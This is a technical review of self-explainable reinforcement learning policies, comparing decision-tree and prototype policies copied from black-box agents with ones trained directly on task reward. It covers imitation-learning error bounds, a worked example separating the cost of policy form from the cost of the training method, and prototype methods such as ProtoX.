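# Self-explainable policies: copying a black-box agent versus training on task reward

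## What is being compared, and how the cost of explanation is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) along with the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers call such a policy a black box because even someone who can see all these numbers can't readily tell from them why the agent took a particular action.

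A self-explainable policy chooses actions by a procedure short enough for a person to inspect. It may be a small decision tree, a formula or a few lines of program, or it may compare the current state with a handful of stored example states, called prototypes. Engineers commonly train such a policy either to copy the actions of a black-box agent that already does the task well, or to learn the task itself from the reward. Both methods produce policies of the same form, but their quality may differ. If the copy does worse than the black box, the copying or the simple form could be to blame, so the gap between them may overstate how much performance an explainable policy must give up.

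### A task, a black box and a policy a person can read

Lunar Lander, a small physics simulation, illustrates these terms. According to the *Lunar Lander* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software library many such tasks come from, the state is eight numbers: two for the lander's position, two for its velocity, one for its tilt, one for its speed of rotation, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. There are four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The reward at each step rises as the lander gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points. A crash subtracts 100 points and a safe landing adds 100. The sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, is the return, and a return of 200 counts as a solution.

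These rules don't specify the right engine to fire in a given state. The return is the only measure of how good the flying was, and it comes after hundreds of small decisions.

In Car Racing, from the same library, the state is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers, and the agent sets steering, gas and brake. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page, a car that visits every tile of the track in 732 frames earns 1,000 points minus 0.1 per frame, or 926.8. Unlike a rule about the lander's tilt, a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean little to a reader. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave this reason in *ProtoX* for using prototypes instead of trees to explain agents that work from images.

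Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the black box as an encoder, which turns the raw state into a vector of features, followed by one linear layer, which turns the features into an action. The linear layer is easy enough to read, but nobody knows what the features mean. Some prototype policies keep the teacher's encoder and replace only what comes after it, so part of the black box remains inside the policy that is supposed to explain itself.

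In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) print a complete, readable policy for Mountain Car, a task with three actions and a state of two numbers. The policy computes a weighted sum of the two numbers for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. A person could run it with a pocket calculator. Kohler and colleagues also point out that "easy to read" can mean that one action is easy to work out by hand or that the whole policy is easy to read. A very deep tree is easy to read only in the first sense, since each decision follows a single path. A form such as a tree therefore does not guarantee that a policy is readable, so researchers normally fix a size too. The policy class is the set of all policies that a form and size allow, such as all trees with at most eight leaves.

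### Training by copying and training on reward

The plainest way to copy is behaviour cloning. The engineer runs the black-box agent, now in the role of teacher, and records the states it met and the actions it took. The student then learns to predict action from state, as in any classification problem. If $a_i$ is the teacher's action in state $s_i$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the student with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$, training minimises

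$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The loss reaches zero when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's action in every recorded state. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, a squared difference often replaces the logarithm. Ragodos and colleagues chose behaviour cloning for ProtoX because it needs only a file of recorded states and actions, with no access to the task, the reward or the inside of the agent. The file covers the teacher's states but not those the student's own errors lead to. So, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns, a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy acts.

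Two refinements of behaviour cloning require more from the teacher. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the student acts in the environment and the teacher labels the states the student reached. Q-DAgger, the scheme behind a well-known tree-copying method called VIPER, also weights each state by how much future reward the student would lose by taking the worst action there, as estimated by the teacher. Kohler and colleagues fit all three methods into one algorithm, which is behaviour cloning with a single round, DAgger with several, and Q-DAgger with the weights switched on. The weights slightly blur the distinction between copying a teacher and training on reward, because a Q-DAgger student never receives a reward but gets some information about reward through the teacher's estimates.

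Reward training drops the teacher. The simple policy acts, collects rewards, and changes its parameters so as to raise its expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the average runs over the episodes that policy $\pi$ itself produces. (Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, which changes none of the reasoning here.) The two objectives differ in where they look. $L$ scores the student on states somebody else chose, and $J$ scores it on the consequences of its own behaviour.

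| | Behaviour cloning | DAgger | Q-DAgger | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeks | least disagreement with the teacher | the same, on states the student reaches | the same, weighted by what a bad action would cost | highest expected return |
| Teacher | recorded actions only | must answer queries | must answer queries and supply value estimates | none |
| Environment | not needed | needed | needed | needed |
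| Task reward | not used | not used | only through the teacher's estimates | needed |

Training on task reward doesn't depend on a black-box agent, but it takes more computation and is harder to do. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, wrote that it usually takes tens of millions of steps of experience for problems of reasonable size, and that trees suit the method badly because their hard yes-or-no splits give no gradient. Reward training also sometimes uses neural networks. The prototype policy of Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, learns from reward with the help of a network that predicts future returns during training. The policy stays readable because the network plays no part in choosing actions afterwards.

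Akrour and colleagues also give the basic argument for training on reward. A policy of limited complexity may need a different strategy from the one that suits a large network. For example, it may need to crawl where the network runs, and a student that copies a runner gets no credit for learning to crawl. Training on reward makes it possible to find the best policy in the class, though the algorithm may not find it. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) make the same case five years later in *SPOT*, a method for optimising tree policies directly. They argue that the best interpretable policy may behave unlike the black-box optimum, in which case imitating that optimum can be counterproductive.

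### A copy that explains and a copy that acts

Whether a loss of return matters depends on what the copy is for. Bewley distinguishes two uses, adapting a distinction that Zhou drew in 2004 for ordinary classifiers. A surrogate is a "scientific instrument" for studying the black box, which stays in control. A replacement is a simple policy that takes over from the black box, which the engineers may then discard.

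For a surrogate the natural measure is fidelity, the share of states in which the copy picks the agent's action. *ReShap* (2026) uses the standard formula,

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{copy}}(s)=\pi_{\text{agent}}(s)\},$$

which counts one for every state in the set $S$ where the two actions agree and zero elsewhere. The formula leaves open which states belong in $S$. Bewley lists the states the black box visits, the states the copy visits when it acts, and states somebody picks out as interesting, and the same copy can score differently on each. For explaining an agent that remains in charge, the states that agent visits are the obvious default.

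A replacement is measured by its return, and fidelity to the black box has no value of its own. If the black box performs poorly, a good replacement should often disagree with it. A surrogate is measured by fidelity, which means, somewhat oddly, that one that outperforms its agent is a bad surrogate, because it hides the flaws an inspector is looking for. Ragodos and colleagues accept this for ProtoX, which they say aims for high fidelity regardless of the explainer's own performance.

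In practice, the copy that scores best on one measure does not always score best on the other. Bewley cites his own earlier experiment with decision trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9 per cent of the driver's actions on unseen data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A different action in one state out of a thousand can cause a crash if that state comes just before a bend. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related gap in regression problems, where simple models with high fidelity to a neural network sometimes predicted the real data worse than linear models trained directly on that data.

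Many papers train for one measure and report the other, and Bewley names several. A reader who sees a copy with a low return therefore needs to know whether it was meant to fly the lander. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, would rather analyse the trained network itself than make either kind of copy, partly because they think that building interpretability into the design "often compromises performance". That belief concerns policies meant to replace the network, and testing it takes some calculation.

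### Splitting the cost in two

Let $\pi_B$ be the black-box agent, $\Pi$ the policy class, $J^*_\Pi$ the best return any policy in the class can reach, and $\pi_L$ the policy that training actually produced. Adding and subtracting $J^*_\Pi$ gives

$$J(\pi_B)-J(\pi_L)=\underbrace{\left[J(\pi_B)-J^*_\Pi\right]}_{\text{cost of the form}}+\underbrace{\left[J^*_\Pi-J(\pi_L)\right]}_{\text{cost of the training method}}.$$

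A self-explainable policy can lose performance because of its form or because of how it was trained. No training method could recover the loss due to form without allowing a larger tree or more prototypes. A better training method would recover the rest without making the policy harder to read. Only the loss due to form should be called the cost of explanation.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) reports a rare case in which both costs are known. For each of 13 small tasks, Vos and Verwer computed the unrestricted optimal policy and used VIPER to copy it into decision trees of depth three (at most eight leaves). Separately, they used a mathematical solver to search for the depth-three tree with the highest return. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1.

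On a 4-by-4 grid of slippery ice with holes in it, the best tree scored 0.96 and the copy 0.67. Of the copy's total loss of 0.33, 0.04 came from the tree form and 0.29 from the training method. On a task that rewards the agent for computing an exclusive-or, which the usual tree-learning algorithms are known to handle badly, the best tree lost nothing and the copy scored 0.34, so the whole loss of 0.66 came from the training method. In blackjack both trees scored 1.00, so neither lost anything. Comparing only the copies with the teacher would have wrongly suggested that small trees do poorly on the ice task and cannot handle the exclusive-or.

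Such knowledge is hard to get. The solver needs a full table of the task's states, rewards and transition probabilities, and within two hours it proved its tree optimal on only 7 of the 13 tasks. Xiong and colleagues have since made the search much faster by breaking it into steps and solving each one exactly, but their method also works with finite lists of states. Lunar Lander has no such list because its positions and speeds are continuous.

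If the best reward possible within the simple class is unknown, comparing a simple policy with its black box measures only the total loss in reward, which combines the loss from the policy's form and the loss from the training method. The loss from the form is never larger than this total, because no trained policy beats the best in its class and so the loss from training cannot be negative. *This State Looks Like That* reports that ProtoSAC, a prototype policy that learns from reward, matches Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard black-box algorithm it builds on. On those tasks, the prototype form therefore loses about nothing relative to SAC. (The loss from the form can even be negative, if the black box falls short of what the class allows.) The match doesn't show whether copying would have done as well. A shortfall is much harder to interpret, because a weak form and a weak training method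 would explain it equally well.

Training the same class of policy both ways puts bounds on how much reward is lost to copying and how much to the policy's restricted form. If the reward-trained tree beats a copied tree of the same size, the difference is a lower bound on the loss from copying, and the reward-trained tree's remaining gap to the black box is an upper bound on the loss from the form. In one of Vos and Verwer's unfinished searches, on a game where a tiger chases an antelope, the copied tree scored −0.10, slightly worse than random, and the best tree the solver had found by the deadline scored 0.52. Of the copy's total loss of 1.10 relative to the black box, at least 0.62 came from the training method and at most 0.48 from the form. These bounds hold only if both trees come from the same class. Comparing a copied tree of eight leaves with a reward-trained tree of fifty would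 mix the two losses again.

### The usual test tasks

Most of the experiments use a few families of tasks, many of them in Gymnasium, an open-source library (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). Classic control has four toy physics problems with states of two to six numbers, including Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a cart. The Box2D family (Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, Car Racing) adds collisions and contact forces. MuJoCo simulates the physics of jointed bodies, and in its tasks the agent must make simulated robots walk, hop or swim by setting continuous forces at the joints. PyBullet is another simulator with similar walking tasks. Akrour and colleagues used its four-legged Ant, whose state has 28 numbers, and obtained a walking gait with as few as ten prototypes. The Atari family runs old video games in an emulator. Agents usually play from the screen image, but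 Kohler and colleagues used a version that lists the objects on screen instead, which gives 20 numbers for Pong and 180 for Seaquest.

Raw returns are not comparable across these tasks. Kohler and colleagues count Pong as solved at 14 points and the running robot HalfCheetah at 3,000, so before pooling results they put each return on a scale from a random policy's return to the black-box expert's. Conclusions about copying also depend on which family of tasks is tested. In their experiments, simple copies almost always matched the expert on the classic control group, in which they include Lunar Lander, but on MuJoCo and Atari even the best copying method fell short of the expert on average.

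## Why copying can cost return, in theory

A student trained by behaviour cloning has seen only states that the teacher reached. Because each action affects which state comes next, one wrong action may take the student to a state the teacher never visited. Its training gives no guidance there, so it is likely to act wrongly again and drift further from the states it was trained on. Researchers call this compounding error. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder to label.

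*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this problem in Super Mario Bros. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. Copies trained on recordings of its play often ran into an obstacle and got stuck there, because the recordings had no examples of Mario standing right against one. Training on more recordings of the same kind didn't help.

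### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much return such errors can cost. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step pays between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the teacher visits. Then, with $\pi_B$ for the black-box teacher and $\pi_L$ for the trained student as before,

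$$J(\pi_B)-J(\pi_L)\le T^2\epsilon .$$

The reasoning is short if the teacher always takes the same action in a given state. Until its first error, the student is in exactly the states the teacher would have reached, so the measured error rate applies. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance of disagreement at step $t$, with average $\epsilon$ over the episode. The chance that the student has erred at least once by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t$, which is at most $T\epsilon$. Now assume the worst, that after one error the student earns nothing while the teacher would have earned 1 at every step. The expected loss at each step is then at most $T\epsilon$, and $T$ such steps add up to $T^2\epsilon$. (If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum comes to $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, roughly half as much.)

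In ordinary classification, $T$ predictions with error rate $\epsilon$ give $T\epsilon$ mistakes, so doubling $T$ doubles the mistakes. When copying a policy, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss. The loss cannot exceed the whole return, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $\epsilon T^2$. The bound is therefore informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/T$. For a task of 1,000 steps, that means a fidelity above 99.9 per cent, which makes it less surprising that Bewley's most faithful trees still crashed.

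The bound describes the worst case, and some tasks reach it. Ross and Bagnell constructed one in which the student's loss grows with the square of the episode length. In many other tasks, a mistake reduces return only slightly because the student can recover, and the bound does not reflect this.

### Labelling the student's own states

DAgger, introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, helps the student learn to recover from its mistakes by having the teacher also label the states the student reached. After each round, the engineer adds the newly labelled states to the earlier ones and retrains the student on all of them. At the end, the engineer keeps the student that did best on held-out data.

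To see what this buys, imagine a policy that follows the student for $t$ steps and then hands over to the teacher for the rest of the episode. With $t=0$ it is the teacher, and with $t=T$ it is the student. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single action of the teacher's with one of the student's. Let $u$ be the most return that a single wrong action can cost when the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Each replacement then costs at most $u$ times the chance of an error, and adding up all $T$ replacements gives

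$$J(\pi_B)-J(\pi_L)\le u\,T\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the student itself visits. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic bound returns.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The student was simple, a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a 25 by 19 image, and the teacher was a person with a joystick. When the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track, so mistakes were recoverable. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were too similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about a thousand labelled frames per round, the kart no longer fell off.

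A weighted sum of pixels can be good enough for that track, but DAgger doesn't expand what a simple student can represent. The $\epsilon$ in its guarantee depends on the lowest error that any policy in the class achieves on the collected states. If no policy in the class matches the teacher everywhere, this error stays above zero no matter how many rounds the engineer runs.

Plain DAgger also penalizes all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extended it to use information about how much each wrong action reduces return. VIPER's weighting of states is based on the same idea.

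### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade researchers regarded the quadratic loss as a basic weakness of behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the choice of loss function and from counting errors one step at a time. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the formula $L(\theta)$ given earlier. If the teacher is deterministic and belongs to the student's class $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

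$$J(\pi_B)-J(\pi_L)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $R$ the largest return an episode can pay. The length $T$ has disappeared, except that $R$ equals $T$ when every step can pay up to 1. Even then the loss grows in proportion to $T$ and not to its square.

Their proof is about whole episodes. Let $\rho$ be the chance that student and teacher disagree anywhere in an episode. The student loses at most $R\rho$ in expected return, because the two earn the same return in any episode where they never disagree. $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. So if $\rho$ is low on the teacher's recordings, it is equally low when the student acts. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because adding up the log-probabilities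 that the student assigns to the teacher's actions in an episode gives the log-probability of the whole sequence.

This seems to contradict *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic loss without further assumptions, even by querying the teacher. Foster and colleagues attribute the difference to policies that have a separate rule for every time step. Learning such a policy means learning $T$ rules, so $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$. Trees and prototype policies normally apply one rule throughout the episode, so they avoid this problem.

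The formula gives a smaller bound on the loss for smaller classes of policies. With a million policies, a maximum return of 10 and 10,000 recorded episodes, the bound is about 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence. A small interpretable class would need few recordings if it contained the teacher. In the experiments of Foster and colleagues, the students' class contained the teacher, or nearly did, because each student had the same network architecture as its teacher. The students' shortfall didn't grow with episode length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex teacher.

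### When the class does not contain the teacher

A tree with eight leaves will rarely reproduce a network with thousands of weights. Researchers call this misspecification, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what it does to copying. (They write mostly about language models, where predicting the next word is a form of behaviour cloning, but they prove their main results on cloning for policies in general.) They ask for a guarantee of the form

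$$D^2(\pi_L,\pi_B)\;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi_B)\;+\;\text{a term that vanishes with more data},$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the episodes two policies produce. It is zero when the policies produce every possible episode equally often. With $C=1$, the student would end up as close to the teacher as its class permits.

Behaviour cloning falls well short of that. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$, so a small unavoidable mismatch can turn into a large one over a long episode. $C$ can even be infinite, because a policy that gives probability zero to an action the teacher took has infinite logarithmic loss, however good it is otherwise. This matters for hard decision trees, which give probability zero to every action but one.

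The growth remains for any method that adds up a loss for each step, whichever loss it uses, and for some methods that train on the student's own states. A method that compares whole episodes can keep $C$ constant, but the calculation is impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ nearly constant as $T$ grows, even for a simple linear class. The mismatch in their example for step-by-step losses is exponentially small, so that proof doesn't establish how much a real student would lose.

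*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from simulated walking tasks. The teachers saw the body's full state, but the students saw only the last few partial observations and so couldn't match the teacher everywhere. When Song and colleagues lengthened the episodes from 50 to 450 steps, the loss from behaviour cloning rose strongly, and the loss from DAgger rose less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such growth in similar tasks with students that could represent the teacher. Song and colleagues conclude that errors may compound more because of misspecification, where the student can't represent the teacher, than because of a shortage of data.

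Continuous actions may add another difficulty. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound even when the teacher and the physics are smooth and deterministic, unless the teacher's recordings cover enough of the state space.

### A different strategy

Matching the teacher closely can be the wrong goal, as the example of crawling and running from Akrour and colleagues shows. If ten prototypes can't express the fine timing that running needs, a copy of a runner might choose nearly the right force most of the time and still fall over, while a crawling policy would cover the distance despite hardly ever agreeing with the runner.

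Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. A humanoid robot that can't jump like a basketball player would do better to attempt a layup, an easier shot from close to the basket, than to copy a dunk. They split the gap between expert and learner into three parts: imperfect search within the class, too little data, and misspecification. This split doesn't show that, even with perfect search and unlimited data, the simple policy that copies its teacher most closely may not be the one with the highest return. In the terms used earlier, the difference in return between those two policies is due to the training method, although neither more computing power nor more recordings will reduce it.

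Copying can't correct this by itself, because a record of the teacher's actions doesn't show what other behaviour would earn. Without the reward, a student can't tell whether crawling earns nearly as much as running or nothing at all, so staying close to the teacher is the sensible choice. Rohatgi and colleagues make this exact for a broad class of tasks. If the reward could be anything within fixed limits, the most a student can lose is proportional to the total variation distance (another standard measure of how far two distributions differ) between its episodes and the teacher's.

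### The ledge and the road

A small example puts numbers on the two costs. An agent stands at a fork, with ten steps to go. One way leads along a ledge that pays 1 a step, and the teacher walks it perfectly and earns 10. The student's class can't express the exact footwork. On the ledge the student errs with probability 0.1 at each step, and an error ends the episode. It collects the payment for step $k$ only if it has made no error in $k$ steps, so it earns on average

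$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}0.9^k\approx 5.86 .$$

The other way is a safe road that pays 0.8 a step. The student can walk it without error and earn 8.

If the best return in the class is 8, the policy's form lowers return by 2 and copying lowers it by another 2.14, for a total loss of 4.14.

Behaviour cloning will still produce a student that takes the ledge, because that student matches the teacher more often. The teacher visits eleven states, the fork and ten points on the ledge. A student that takes the ledge differs from the teacher in one of them on average, so its fidelity is 91 per cent. A student that takes the road also differs at the fork. Even if it would have walked the ledge equally well, it differs in two states on average, so its fidelity is 82 per cent.

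DAgger makes no difference here, because an error ends the episode and leaves no later states for the teacher to label, and at the fork the teacher always answers "ledge". Estimates of each path's value don't help either if they come from the teacher. The teacher values the ledge at 10 and the road at 8, but those are the returns it would get by walking the paths itself.

The return lost by copying depends heavily on how often the student slips. The table varies only the slip rate and leaves the ledge and the road unchanged. Each slip rate is assumed to be the lowest the class permits.

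| Chance of an error per step | Copy earns on the ledge | Best return in the class | Cost of the form | Cost of copying | Quadratic bound on the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.86 | 8.00 (road) | 2.00 | 2.14 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 7.62 | 8.00 (road) | 2.00 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9.47 | 9.47 (ledge) | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |

At an error rate of 0.10, the quadratic bound is uninformative because it allows the copy to lose all 10 points. DAgger's bound is no better, since an error on the first step loses the whole return, which makes $u$ equal to 10. The tighter bound, $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, gives 5.5, compared with a true loss of 4.14. At an error rate of 0.01, it gives 0.55, compared with 0.53. All these bounds limit the total loss, and none separates the loss due to the policy's form from the loss due to the training method.

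At an error rate of about 4.1 per cent, the ledge and the road are equally good for the student. Below that rate, the teacher's strategy is also the student's best, so copying loses no return. A different strategy is therefore better only when the student's policy class is too weak to carry out the teacher's strategy reliably but can represent another that works. A slightly larger tree may remove the problem.

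### Why reward training can do worse

Copying a black-box agent avoids most of the difficulties of training on task reward, which requires finding good behaviour without an example to follow, judging it from noisy returns, and improving a policy that may have no useful gradient.

A student on the safe road earns 0.8 from the first step, so it needs little exploration to find out that the road is good. Suppose instead that the road has ten junctions with two branches each, that only one route gets through, and that the 8 points arrive at the end. A student choosing at random would get through once in 1,024 episodes on average, and until it did, nothing in its returns would favour the road. With twenty junctions, it would get through about once in a million episodes. If a teacher knows the route, a student that copies it gets through without any search. This is a large part of copying's appeal.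 Foster and colleagues note that imitation removes the need to explore and often trains much more stably, and *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) makes the same case for copying a teacher that sees more than its student.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Jia and co-workers about policy classes that don't contain the expert. For some of these classes, any algorithm that gets close to the best policy in the class needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, which can be as high as $2^T$. This holds even if the algorithm can test any action in any state, or ask how much the expert would earn after it. Training on reward is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to find the best policy in the class in a reasonable time.

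Returns are also noisy. In the original example, the student's return from the ledge averages 5.86, with a standard deviation of about 3.8 between episodes. In 39 per cent of episodes it is 9 or 10, which is more than the road ever gives. A student that tried each route once would often choose the wrong one. A hundred tries of each would settle this one choice, but a policy for a walking robot makes hundreds of choices in an episode, and the return doesn't show which of them raised or lowered it, whereas a teacher's label applies to one action in one state.

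Reward training usually improves a policy by changing its parameters slightly in the direction that raises the return. Bewley noted that a tree's hard splits give no such direction. For example, if a tree fires an engine when the tilt exceeds 0.1, moving the threshold to 0.1001 will usually change no action in a batch of recorded states. Copying avoids this problem because ordinary tree-growing algorithms can fit labelled examples without a gradient. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) therefore still trained the tree by copying, but changed what the copy is scored on. The exact search methods of 2023 and 2025 described earlier also need no gradients, but they require a finite list of states.

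Prototype policies have a related problem. Akrour and colleagues wanted every prototype to be a state the agent had visited, because prototypes adjusted freely by gradient descent were much harder to interpret. But picking states from a list is a discrete choice with no gradient. The simplest rule, to take the action of the nearest prototype, was also hard to train. They replaced it with a blend in which every prototype influences the action and closer ones count for more. The blend is easier to train on reward but somewhat harder to read, because a reader must weigh several prototypes to understand one action.

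These difficulties can make reward training worse than copying even in the ledge example. In the last row of the table, a well-trained student slips only once in a hundred steps, and the ledge is its best choice. Early in training, however, it will slip far more often. While its error rate is above 4.1 per cent, the road gives a higher return, so a student trained on reward will learn to take the road. It then gets no more practice on the ledge and may never become good enough at it to benefit from switching. Its return is 8, which is 1.47 below the best it could achieve. A student that copies the teacher practises the ledge from the start and reaches that best return of 9.47.

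### When each method should win

Copying should do well if the policy class can express something very close to the teacher's policy, or if mistakes are easy to undo and the teacher is available to label the states the student reaches. It has a further advantage when rewards are rare, or when the policy is a hard decision tree that gradients can't train. Reward training should do better if the class is clearly too weak for the teacher's strategy, an easier strategy gets nearly as much return, and mistakes in following the teacher's strategy greatly reduce return. It also needs rewards that arrive often enough to guide the search, and either a policy that gradients can train or a task small enough for exact search.

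Randomness in the task also matters. Song and colleagues compared the methods directly and found that, without added noise, DAgger reached the best return on all three of their walking tasks and did so faster than reinforcement learning, while behaviour cloning kept up only on the easiest. When they added random disturbances to the motors, reinforcement learning pulled ahead as the disturbances grew. Their explanation is that in a predictable world a student can infer from recent observations what it can't see directly, whereas noise keeps making the true state uncertain again. The teacher sees the true state and never has to act under that uncertainty, so its actions are a poor guide for a student that does.

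Their students were neural networks that lacked information, rather than simple policies that lacked capacity, so the result applies to interpretable policies only by analogy. A tree with eight leaves is limited in a similar way, because it treats all the states in a leaf alike and must choose one action where the teacher may choose several. Song and colleagues point out that this does little harm if the teacher acts similarly in similar states.

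This suggests choosing a teacher that is easier to copy. Song and colleagues trained several teachers for a task with a fixed level of motor noise, some under heavier noise than the task had. Some of these were better to copy than the teacher trained at the task's own noise level, substantially so for the humanoid and modestly for the dog, because the heavier noise had pushed them towards smoother behaviour. In the ledge example, a teacher trained to expect stumbles would take the road, and a student that copied it would earn 8, the best return in its class.

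## Experiments with prototype policies trained to copy an agent

A copy should do well when its policy class contains something close to the teacher. Most prototype policies that learn by copying meet this condition by keeping the teacher's encoder, which is most of its network, and learning only what comes after it. Several of them earn as much reward as their teachers. Others with the same teacher and encoder earn far less, so the encoder can't fully explain why the successful copies do well.

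### How a prototype layer chooses an action

A prototype policy favours the actions that go with the stored examples closest to the current state. Comparing raw images would work badly, because if Mario stands two steps further to the right, many pixels change but the situation hardly does. The encoder $f$ therefore first turns the state $s$ into a feature vector $z=f(s)$. Each prototype $p_j$ is also a feature vector, and the policy measures how far $z$ lies from it:

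$$d_j=\lVert z-p_j\rVert .$$

A small distance should count for a lot and a large one for little, so the next step converts distance into similarity. In ProtoX, Ragodos and colleagues use an exponential (left). A later family of policies, PW-Net and its variants, uses a logarithm (right):

$$\text{sim}_j=e^{-\beta d_j}\qquad\qquad \text{sim}_j=\log\frac{d_j^2+1}{d_j^2+c}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$, as in ProtoX, a distance of 10 gives a similarity of 0.61 and a distance of 60 gives 0.05. In the logarithmic formula, $c$ is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If $c$ is 0.0001, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a distance of 10 gives 0.01, so one very close prototype can outweigh many moderately close ones.

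Each action $a$ then gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$e_a=\sum_j w_{a,j}\,\text{sim}_j .$$

Resemblance to prototype $j$ raises the score of action $a$ if the weight $w_{a,j}$ is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. If the actions are separate buttons, the policy chooses the button with the highest score. For a continuous control such as steering, the score can be the action. Suppose steering depends on two prototypes, a right-hand bend with weight 1 and a left-hand bend with weight −1. If the squared distances are 1.5 and 9, the similarities are 0.51 and 0.11, and the car steers about 0.4 to the right on a scale from −1 to 1. A person can check this sum and look at the pictures of both bends.

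Getting the pictures takes one more step. During training, gradient descent moves each prototype freely through feature space, and the point where it ends up usually corresponds to no state that anyone could look at. Projection solves this by replacing the prototype with the encoding of the nearest recorded state. If $D$ is the set of recorded states,

$$p_j\leftarrow f(s^*),\qquad s^*=\arg\min_{s\in D}\lVert f(s)-p_j\rVert .$$

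Projection also moves the prototype from the position found in training, which changes every action score that depends on it. The policy can adjust its weights afterwards only if projection happens before training ends.

A reader still can't see why the encoder places two states close together, and the prototypes themselves can be puzzling. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent that ProtoX copied fired at enemies before they appeared on screen, so some prototypes show a submarine shooting at nothing. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoX doesn't show users that the agent is anticipating enemies.

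### ProtoX and the frames where the action changes

ProtoX (2022) trains its own encoder without using the teacher's network. The encoder learns from sets of four game frames: an anchor, a frame from about the same time that received the same action, a frame from about the same time that received a different action, and a frame from much earlier or later. Training pulls the encodings of the first two frames together, pushes the third away from the anchor, and pushes the third and fourth apart.

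This teaches the encoder which frames look alike, but frames that look different may still require the same action. For example, Mario has to jump over both pipes and holes. Ragodos and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and add a linear layer $A$ that can move such frames closer together. A penalty on $\lVert A^\top A-I\rVert^2$ keeps the layer from changing distances much, so frames that look alike mostly stay close together.

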